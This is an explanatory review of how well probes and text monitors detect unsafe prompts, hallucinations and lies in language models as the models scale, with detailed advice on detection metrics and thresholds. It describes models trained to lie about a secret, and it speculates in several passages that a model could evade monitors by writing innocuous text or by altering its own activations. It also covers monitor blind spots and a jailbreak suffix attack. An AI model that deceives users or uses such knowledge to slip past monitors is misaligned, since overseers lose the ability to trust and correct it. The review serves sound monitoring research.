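# How the detectability of unsafe inputs and behaviours changes as AI models scale

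## What is being detected, and why size might matter

Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, monitor them with detectors. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely a prompt or an answer is to be unsafe, false or deceptive. The model being monitored is called the subject model. Some detectors read the subject model's input and output text, while others read the numbers it computes internally while processing that text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already runs detectors on Gemini's internal numbers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

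Researchers usually measure a model's size, or scale, by its number of parameters, the values set during training. The open models they study range from under a billion parameters to about a trillion. Wu and Wei (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that safety teams have to rebuild a detector that reads a model's internal numbers for every new model, without knowing beforehand how good it will be. There are decent reasons to expect detection to get easier as models grow, and also to expect it to get harder.

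### Activations and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the tokens that came before, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, has 28 layers, each of which produces 3,584 activations per token.

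A linear probe is about the simplest detector that can read activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They required that a probe measure the model without ever changing it.

To build one for harmful requests, a team collects example requests and labels each one harmful or harmless. It runs them all through the subject model and records the activations at one layer, often one near the middle. A fitting procedure then picks one weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low:

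score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose a model had only two activations, so that every request was a point on a plane, and the probe had w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A request at (2, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and a request at (0.5, 1) scores 0.75 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.75. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns these scores into something like probabilities, here 0.88 and 0.32. The points that score zero form a straight line, and fitting the probe means finding the line that best separates the two kinds of request. With 3,584 activations, the line becomes a flat surface in 3,584-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same.

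The last step is to set a threshold. A borderline request at (1, 0.5) scores 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.62. A team that raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 stops flagging this request, but also bothers fewer innocent users. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on separate validation examples by minimising a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

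Real requests have many tokens, so the team also has to decide how to get one score from all of them. Wu and Wei's simplest probe uses only the last token. The standard linear probe in the Gemini work averages over all tokens, so one harmful sentence in a very long document barely changes the average. Some of the Gemini probes therefore use the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens.

Alain and Bengio point out that the raw bytes of an image file hold at least as much information about a lion in the photograph as the displayed picture does, but a person can recognise the lion only from the picture. Similarly, a model's layers cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it until a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. For probes,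 model size therefore matters if a larger model makes the distinction between harmful and harmless (or true and false) easier to read in this way than a smaller one does.

A probe that scores well has found some pattern that separates its examples, but that pattern may not be the one the probe is named for. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before training, when its weights were random, and the probe error still dropped from 8% to 2%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) treats the risk of such a mismatch as a long-standing problem, and recommends fitting probes for truth on deceptive contexts as well as cooperative ones wherever labelled deceptive examples exist.

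### Unsafe inputs, factual errors and deception

An unsafe input is a prompt that asks for something harmful, whether openly or in disguise. The label depends only on the request, so a person can in principle assign it without knowing anything about the subject model. Assigning it can still be difficult. In one of Wu and Wei's test pairs, the harmful prompt asks which home printer prints passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. Kramár and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, an attacker's prompt can look very much like a defender's.

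Whether a model's statement counts as a factual error depends on facts about the world. People usually call these errors hallucinations when the model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists several causes, including prompts unlike anything in the training data and mistakes in the training data that the model repeats. These two causes should look different inside the model. Its internal states may show signs of uncertainty when it is guessing, but it may process a popular misconception it has learned exactly as it processes a truth, in which case an uncertainty detector would miss the error.

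Whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. The training might instead have made it believe the claim or repeat it by reflex. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers trained models with a secret and checked for the belief in the models' written reasoning. One of these models treats the user as female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and picks the feminine endings, but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

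Deception also comes in several forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a probe design that worked well on strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading, did poorly across a wider range of deception datasets. AI developers also want a detector to distinguish a model that is misleading its user from one that is playing a villain on request.

### What a detector can read

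Evidence can come from a model's written text as well as its activations. In many current models, this text includes reasoning written before the answer. A text monitor is a second LLM that reads all this text and gives a verdict. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says that such monitors can be precise and can inspect an answer before the user receives it, but that frequent calls to a second model add cost and delay. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a comparably capable LLM could double the cost. A probe instead reuses activations that the subject model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues' cheapest good arrangement used a probe for the clear cases and sent only the doubtful 8% or so to an LLM. Its error rate was lower than that of either method alone, though with wide error bars.

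The remaining source is the model's output probabilities. If a model gave its chosen words low probability, it may have been guessing. This signal takes almost no extra computation and is competitive with probes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares the two as detectors of wrong answers and finds that the better one depends on model size. The probe was slightly ahead on the two smallest models, with 117 and 160 million parameters. Above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output beat the probe on six of seven models. The probe's one remaining advantage is that it can give a reading before the model has written anything.

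So whether detection improves with size can depend on the detector, even for the same models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites findings that probes detected deception as well as text monitors or better in several settings, but that access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditor in another.

### Why detection might get easier

The first argument is about geometry. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sets out the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model encodes high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. A linear probe is designed to detect such directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why the hypothesis might hold. In a simplified mathematical model, next-token prediction and the tendencies of the standard training algorithm together push concepts into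 linear form. It does not follow that concepts become more linear as models grow, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad review of the field, listed the effect of scaling on learned representations among what researchers still needed to understand.

There is some evidence that larger models represent concepts more similarly. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that better-performing models arrange concepts more alike, as one would expect if they were converging on the same clean structure. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes the broader claim that networks converge on a shared picture of reality as they scale. Larger models can look more similar for purely statistical reasons, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests the claim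 with a correction for this. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the growth in overall similarity vanished after the correction, but larger models were still more alike in which items they placed near each other. This supports linear probes less than it might seem to, because a probe needs one straight boundary to work across the whole space, and similar neighbours do not guarantee one.

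The second argument is that larger models are better at estimating whether their own answers are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that on multiple-choice questions the probabilities models gave to their answers matched how often they were right, and that this match, called calibration, improved with size in almost all cases. A detector of factual errors can use these probabilities directly. Stated confidence is less useful. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) had models state their confidence in words and found a median between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size. Calibration still improved, but only because accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that hardly changed. If a model always claims to be 90% sure, its stated confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever its size.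 *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that calibration in free-running text improved so slowly that cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

If these arguments are right, a probe with the same design, trained on the same labelled examples, should make fewer mistakes on a larger model. It should also need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

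### Why it might get harder

Larger models make fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tracked factual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 0.74 to 0.29 as the models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But errors increasingly came in runs: an unsupported claim made another one 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. Semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning, gave the later errors in a run scores about 30% lower than the first, perhaps because the earlier errors made the model's answers more consistent.

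This is good evidence that the detector has a blind spot, but weaker evidence that the blind spot grows with model size. The score dropped by 28% for the smallest model and 34% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is not much of a trend. Later errors outnumbered first errors six to one in the smallest model but only about two to one in the largest of the four tested, so a smaller share of the largest model's errors were of the kind the detector is weak at catching.

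Concepts may also drift away from human ones. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) measured how well a model's surprisal at each word (how improbable the model rates it) predicts how long people take to read it. The fit was best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny amount by modern standards, and then got worse. Drift would make it harder to look inside a model and recognise its concepts. It matters less to a probe, which learns from labels and can use any direction that separates them, even if the concept behind it is unfamiliar to people, but it would still hurt a probe if the model stopped representing the distinction people care about.

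The last worry is that a model might conceal what it is doing. It could evade a text monitor by writing innocuous text while doing something else. Its activations would be harder to disguise, though perhaps not impossible. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted concepts in models' activations and asked whether the models noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best. Models could also change their own activations when told to "think about" something. Both abilities were highly unreliable, and no model in the experiments was trying to hide from a probe. But a model could use such abilities for concealment, and they may improve with capability.

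If the pessimistic view is right, a detector's misses will be concentrated among the errors and lies that matter most, even if its average score holds steady. Detection should also fail more sharply on models that have some reason to hide than on models that merely make mistakes.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, expected interpretability to fall, rise and then fall again as models get stronger. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which Olah called "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Interpretability drops as models become complex but lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and so use confused ones. It rises again as stronger models form crisper concepts.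 Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. At about human-level performance, interpretability starts to fall permanently, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, because the concepts stay crisp but become alien. Olah added in the discussion that he pictured this last decline as a matter of effort, with abstractions that are very useful to anyone who can absorb them but take more and more work to understand.

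Two later studies of image models bear on the curve. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the climb. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a single unit of a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. More than 130,000 answers about nine models gave no evidence that larger models or larger training sets help people choose correctly. The oldest of the nine was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, and the newest designs did worse. AlexNet was not included, so the climb Olah saw may be real but have stopped at InceptionV1.

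Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested something close to the final descent. As image classifiers improved to about 70% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, their internal units became better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Above that accuracy, the predictions got worse. They recovered when the researchers trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, so the decline is not inevitable.

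How much of this carries over to language models is doubtful, even to Olah. In a later reply under the post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he explained that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. He offered rival explanations for the pattern, including superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units, so that one unit responds to several unrelated things. He suspected that superposition is the main factor in language models, and that they differ from image models in this respect. In the same post, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that tiny language models are fairly easy to interpret and larger ones harder, with no sign of the early valley.

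The curve also describes a different task from detection. Olah had in mind a person trying to understand a network's units, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested units one at a time, whereas a probe combines thousands of them. Superposition makes single units hard to interpret, but a probe can still pick out a direction that spans many units. Detection may well improve even as models become harder for people to understand.

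### Will this detector work on the next model?

A probe trained on one model cannot be reused on the next, because its weights are fitted to the first model's activations. A larger model usually has more activations per token, so the old weights are the wrong length, and where the lengths happen to match, the activations mean something different. A team can still reuse the labelled examples, the choice of layer and the fitting procedure. A text monitor can run unchanged on the next model's output, but that model is better at writing.

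Wu and Wei tested how predictable the recipe's results are. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. They measured error as one minus AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad example above a random good one. Error fell with model size in every family. A curve fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

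That is encouraging for a team whose next model is a larger version of the current one and whose users behave as before. But new models often differ in more than size. Cooney and colleagues ran four lie detectors on 31 models that they had instructed to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on models trained to lie. For the three detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities, accuracy fell from 81–85% on the original models under instruction to 50–65% on the trained ones. These figures weight lies and honest answers equally, so guessing would score 50%.

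## Choosing a measure that can be compared across model sizes

Wu and Wei evaluated their probes by AUROC, while Cooney and colleagues evaluated their lie detectors by a form of accuracy, so readers can't compare their results directly. The choice of measure can also affect whether detectability appears to rise or fall with model size, because one standard measure can rise while another falls for the same answers from the same two models.

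### What happens when a model errs less

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them wrong. A detector flags 400 of the 500 wrong answers and 50 of the 500 right ones. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad cases it flags, is 0.8. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good cases it flags, is 0.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases flagged and the share of good cases passed, which is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, which is 400 out of 450, or 89%.

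Now suppose a larger model gets only 5% of the questions wrong, and the detector has the same TPR and FPR on it. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so precision drops to 40 out of 135, or 30%. In general, if p is the base rate (the share of all cases that are bad):

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all cases that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags wrongly. As p falls, correct flags become rarer and false alarms more common, even if the detector ranks cases just as well as before.

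A team that tracked only precision would conclude that the larger model is harder to monitor. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, would lead them to the opposite conclusion because it rises from 85% to 89.5%, although a detector that flagged nothing would score 95% on the larger model. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. The number of wrong answers the detector misses, which is probably what users care about most, falls from 100 to 10.

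The fall in precision still matters to whoever reviews the flagged answers, because a larger share of them are false alarms. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector caught 77% of attacks at an FPR of 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. Precision also depended on the type of harmless session, at 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A fair comparison between model sizes therefore needs the same mix of harmless cases as well as the same base rate.

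In practice, TPR may also fall as models grow if the remaining errors are harder to spot. A drop in precision could come from this fall in TPR or from a change in the base rate.

### AUROC and AUC-PR

TPR, FPR, precision and balanced accuracy all depend on where the team sets the threshold, while AUROC covers every threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) notes that AUROC does not change with the base rate, or when someone rescales the scores without changing their order.

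This makes AUROC a good measure of whether a detector can tell the two kinds of case apart at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception probes, uses it this way and leaves performance at strict false positive rates to future work.

AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision against TPR. Precision depends on the base rate, so AUC-PR does too. A detector that scores cases at random has an AUC-PR of roughly the base rate, whereas its AUROC is 0.5. The detector from Abbasi and colleagues with 7.6% precision had an AUC-PR of 0.156 when 1% of sessions were attacks and 0.523 when 10% were, while its AUROC was 0.879 in both cases.

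The choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend with model size. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on models that answer questions about medical images, including the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's MedGemma. The smaller version hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers and the larger in 61.1%. For a detector that scores each answer by its least probable token, AUROC rose from 0.592 on the smaller model to 0.809 on the larger, while AUC-PR fell from 0.856 to 0.820. The AUC-PR of random scoring roughly equals the share of answers that are hallucinated, so it fell too, from about 0.765 to 0.611. The detector's lead over random scoring therefore more than doubled, even though its AUC-PR fell.

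AUROC rose and AUC-PR fell for seven of the nine detectors. The strongest detector, which uses the model's activations, got slightly worse on both measures. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect, but a falling base rate complicates this finding too, because it relies on AUC-PR, which tends to fall with the base rate.

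Researchers have often preferred AUC-PR when bad cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead people about how reliable a classifier is on such data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, replied that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUC-PR. They proved that the two measures can be written in nearly the same form:

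AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − p) · average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

Both averages are taken over thresholds set at the score of each bad case in turn. The division in the second formula gives extra weight to false alarms among the highest scores, where the detector flags few cases. Correcting the order of two neighbouring cases raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUC-PR more near the top.

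AUC-PR therefore suits a team that can review only the highest-scoring cases. To compare it across model sizes, the team should compute it at one common base rate. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) does this by replacing each dataset's base rate, p, in the precision formula with a fixed reference value.

### From AUROC to the share of cases caught

A company with millions of innocent users may tolerate an FPR of only 1% or less, and even an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't determine how many bad cases a detector would catch at that rate.

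The usual way to estimate this assumes that good and bad cases both have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Measure scores in standard deviations, put the average good case at 0, and call the average bad case d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The difference between a random bad score and a random good score is then also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

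AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. To flag 1% of good cases, the threshold has to sit at z = 2.326, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. The share of bad cases above the same threshold is:

TPR = Φ(d′ − z)

At a 1% FPR, z is 2.326. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has a d′ of 1.81, so it catches Φ(1.81 − 2.326), or about 30%, of positives. With an AUROC of 0.95, d′ equals z, so the detector catches half. At a 5% FPR, z is only 1.645.

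| AUROC | d′ | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 32% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 90% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% |

The assumption of equal spread matters a lot. Under Gneiting and Vogel's formulas for unequal spreads, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to catching about 4% of bad cases at a 1% FPR if the good scores are twice as spread out as the bad ones, and about 61% if they are half as spread out. Two models with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of bad cases at the same FPR.

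Real detectors can catch more or fewer cases than the formula predicts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a published deception probe with an AUROC of 0.963 that caught 87% of cases at a 1% FPR, where the formula predicts 58%. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 19% of them at a 1% FPR, where the formula predicts 71%. It caught 57% at a 2% FPR and all of them at 5%. *AgentDecept* is not a clean test of the formula, because it had only 37 false reports and counted false alarms per turn but detections per whole run.

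*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) found a clearer failure with MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for an attack that appends a specially chosen suffix to the request. The formula predicts that MTK would catch about 72% of these attacks at a 5% FPR, but it caught 11%. Nearly all the attacks scored just below the threshold. Lowering it slightly would have caught every attack and raised the FPR to 7.6%. The formula roughly estimates the detection rate from an AUROC, but performance at a 1% FPR should be measured directly.

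### Ceiling effects

AUROC can't exceed 1.0, so improvements look smaller as a detector approaches that limit. Under the normal assumption, going from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the share of unsafe cases caught at a 1% FPR by about one percentage point, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by about eleven. On a plot of AUROC against model size, the two improvements would look the same size, so a reader could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped. Plotting d′, or one minus AUROC on a logarithmic scale, spreads out the results near the limit.

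In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), averaging 20 noisy runs of a detector raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, but its AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.978.

A ceiling may also mean that the test is too easy. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, a simple detector based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.999 because the generated examples of each kind followed their own templates. Its AUROC was only 0.520 on a different benchmark. If subject models of every size score 0.99 on such a test, the flat line is weak evidence about their activations. To catch this problem, *PARALLAX* (2026) compares any detector whose AUROC exceeds 0.85 with a baseline that uses only the text, and treats a gap of less than 0.05 as a warning.

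Strict measures have the opposite problem. A detector with a d′ of 0.5 catches 3% of bad cases at a 1% FPR, so a series of small models could improve noticeably in AUROC while their TPR stays close to zero.

### Setting the threshold again for each model

Scores from two subject models have no common scale, even if both detectors were built the same way. Suppose every score on the larger model is half a standard deviation higher than on the smaller one. AUROC does not change, but the threshold that gave a 1% FPR on the smaller model flags 3.4% of safe cases on the larger one. A shift in scores can also lower balanced accuracy. With a d′ of 2 and the threshold halfway between the average scores of the safe and unsafe cases, balanced accuracy is 0.84. If all scores rise by one standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, it falls to 0.74, even though the scores separate the two classes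 as well as before.

The team should therefore choose a new threshold for each model, using benign cases that resemble real traffic and are kept out of testing. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 tidy, curated prompts, but on real users' prompts MTK's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the subject model.

Small calibration sets also add noise. With 200 prompts, a threshold set for a 5% FPR depends on the ten highest scores, and one set for 1% depends on only two. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, even at the 5% setting, chance alone could plausibly push the true FPR to about 9%. Errors in the threshold can also change which model looks best. When they calibrated MTK on about 1,000 real prompts for a 1% FPR, it caught 37% of attacks on Vicuna and 17% on Llama-3, though its AUROC was lowest on Vicuna and highest on Llama-3. On fresh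 prompts, the FPR was 2.0% for Vicuna and 0.6% for Llama-3, so at least part of Vicuna's lead came from a looser threshold.

### Confidence intervals at every size

Differences between models are often no larger than the noise. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the AUROC of two standard probes varied by at most 0.011 between Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Even with over 800 attacks and about as many harmless sessions, Abbasi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.879 had a 95% interval of 0.862 to 0.895.

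For factual errors, the uncertainty tends to be greatest for the largest model, because it makes the fewest errors to test on. In the example of 1,000 answers, the 95% margin on a TPR of 0.8 is about 3.5 percentage points for the small model, which makes 500 errors, and 11 points for the large one, which makes 50. The team can narrow the larger model's margin by collecting more of its answers until they include enough errors.

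These intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the test cases many times and records how much the result varies. When two models are tested on the same prompts, each resample should use the same prompts for both, so that a batch of hard ones affects them equally. A bootstrap over test cases misses any variation from the detector's training data. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the example prompts that MTK uses for comparison, its detection of the suffix attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Measuring that variation requires repeating the whole procedure with several training samples.

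### What to report

A study that compares detection across model sizes should give the following for every model, each with a confidence interval:

- AUROC, because it measures how well the detector ranks cases whatever the base rate. Near the ceiling, d′ or one minus AUROC is easier to read.
- TPR at a 1% FPR, because that is closer to how companies would use the detector. Adding the figure for 5% helps when most results at 1% are near zero. Both should come with a breakdown by type of attack or error, since a good average can hide a type that the detector misses completely.
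- The FPR that the chosen threshold actually produces on new, ordinary traffic, because otherwise a loose threshold can pass for a better detector.
- The model's own base rate, and precision at one base rate shared by all the models. The shared rate keeps the comparison fair, and the model's own rate allows a team to work out how many false alarms it would have to review.
- The share of all cases that are bad and go unflagged, p·(1 − TPR), because a larger model can be safer overall even if its few remaining errors are harder to catch.

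Balanced accuracy is a reasonable substitute for AUROC when a detector gives only a yes or no, as some text monitors do. AUC-PR is worth adding if reviewers will see only the highest-scoring items, as long as it is computed at the same base rate for every model.

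## Comparing models of different sizes fairly

Across the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the error of Wu and Wei's probes for false statements fell by about 14% per doubling of size. A team that tested only two neighbouring sizes could have estimated that doubling the size cuts the error by a third or raises it by 6%, depending on the pair. Models of different sizes also differ in depth, width, training and often release date, any of which can produce an apparent effect of size.

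### Which model is growing

A study can scale the subject model, the detector or both. A text monitor is clearly separate from the subject model, so a team can keep the monitor fixed and test it on increasingly large subject models, or keep the subject model fixed and use a larger monitor. The second experiment can't show whether larger subject models are harder to monitor. If the team scales both together, the trend may look flat only because the better monitor makes up for a subject model that is harder to monitor.

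Probes are harder to compare fairly because they take the subject model's own activations as input. Wu and Wei's more elaborate probe scores every token using all layers, so it grows from 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 655,360 on the largest. To check whether the extra layers explained the improvement with scale, they compared models that have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Over 18 such comparisons, the larger model's error was about 30% lower on average, in line with the trend in parameters. Enlarging the detector alone, by replacing their simpler linear probe with a small neural network, changed AUROC by only about 0.001 on average.

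Comparisons across model sizes can also confuse a change in how well the model reads with a change in the test. All of Wu and Wei's models read the same prewritten text, including the refusal at the end of each jailbreak example. A lower error therefore means that the larger model is better at reading text it didn't write, which is what a team needs to know about unsafe inputs. With hallucinations and lies, the subject model writes the test cases itself, so using a larger model changes both the reader and the test.

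### What counts as size

Models are usually compared by parameter count, but a mixture-of-experts model has two counts, total and active, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Wu and Wei probed a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, and found an error of 0.044. The trend line for ordinary Qwen3.5 models reaches that error at about 13 billion parameters.

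Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and differences in text can outweigh differences in parameters. The open OLMo-3 family includes checkpoints saved during training. After 15,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model had a probe error of 0.177, well above the 0.111 of the finished 7-billion-parameter model. Later training also affects probe error. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 had errors 13% to 40% below those of the base models, so a plot that mixes base and instruction-tuned models could show almost any slope.

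A capability index, such as an average over benchmarks, puts models from different families and years on one axis. Cooney and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that lie detectors did better on more capable models. But capability is an outcome of training, and whatever raised it, such as more data or a better training method, may also have changed detectability independently of capability. Parameter count is the cleaner axis within a family, and compute and capability are worth reporting beside it.

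### One family, several sizes

Comparing models from different families mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else the developers changed. On Wu and Wei's fitted line, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters has an error of about 0.11, while the older Qwen1.5 model with 4 billion has 0.14. Families also differ in how much size helps. Each doubling of model size cuts the error of the all-layer probe by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3.

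Estimating the reduction per doubling within one family requires a wide range of sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted their curve to any four neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, which span roughly a factor of ten or more, the estimate stayed between 11% and 16%. Many families have too few sizes for this, and models that share a name may not have been trained the same way. Llama's 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, for example, come from different releases.

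### Which layer to read

Layer 16 is two-thirds of the way through the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only a fifth of the way through the largest, so it makes little sense to compare models at the same layer number. Comparing them at the last layer is also unfair, because it would exaggerate the benefit of size. Wu and Wei found that the best single layer for their simpler probe was 64% to 80% of the way through at every size. Using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the smallest model and by 0.018 on the largest.

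One remedy is to fix the probe's relative depth in advance. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used 70% for both of its models. This prevents a team from choosing whichever depth gives the result it wants, but the best depth varies with the model and with what the probe is meant to detect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) trained probes to detect mistakes planted in earlier steps of arithmetic problems. The best layer was 39% of the way through Llama 3.2 3B and 64% of the way through Qwen3-4B. If a signal moves between layers as models grow, a probe at a fixed depth may miss it even though it is still present.

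Choosing the layer separately for each model avoids this, as long as the team chooses it on validation data and tests on fresh cases. If the team chooses and tests on the same cases, the larger model gets an unfair advantage, because its 80 layers offer more chances of a lucky score than the smaller model's 24.

### Taking out the model's confidence

A probe for errors may only be measuring the confidence that the output probabilities already show. Carmichael (2026) used 26 open models to test how much of the signal remains after accounting for confidence.

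The subject model reads Wikipedia text and predicts each next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a badly predicted token has a high loss. Carmichael fitted a linear formula that predicts this loss from the highest probability the model gave to any token (its confidence) and the norm (overall length) of its activation vector. The residual is the real loss minus the predicted loss. A positive residual means the model did worse than its confidence suggested. A linear probe then learns to tell positive residuals from negative ones.

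On new text, Carmichael scored the probe by partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together once a third is accounted for. With a single control, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here x is the probe's score, y is the loss, z is the model's doubt (the opposite of its confidence), and each r is an ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose the probe's score and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with doubt. Doubt alone would give the score and the loss a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Subtracting this from 0.5 leaves 0.14, and dividing by 0.64 to adjust for the variation that doubt explains gives a partial correlation of 0.22. If the raw correlation had been 0.36, the partial correlation would be zero, and the probe would add nothing to the confidence score. Carmichael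 did the same calculation with ranks instead of raw values and with both controls at once.

Across the 14 models where Carmichael compared raw and controlled correlations, the controls reduced the correlation by 60% on average, and by between 44% and 76% in individual models. Almost all of the reduction came from controlling for confidence. In the smallest GPT-2 model, controlling for the norm alone changed nothing, while controlling for confidence cut the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289.

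The remaining correlation depends on which controls are used. Entropy, which measures how spread out the output probabilities are, is as freely available as the top probability. When Carmichael added entropy as a control, the partial correlation for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.240 to 0.103. A partial correlation that low would count as a lost signal under the standard controls.

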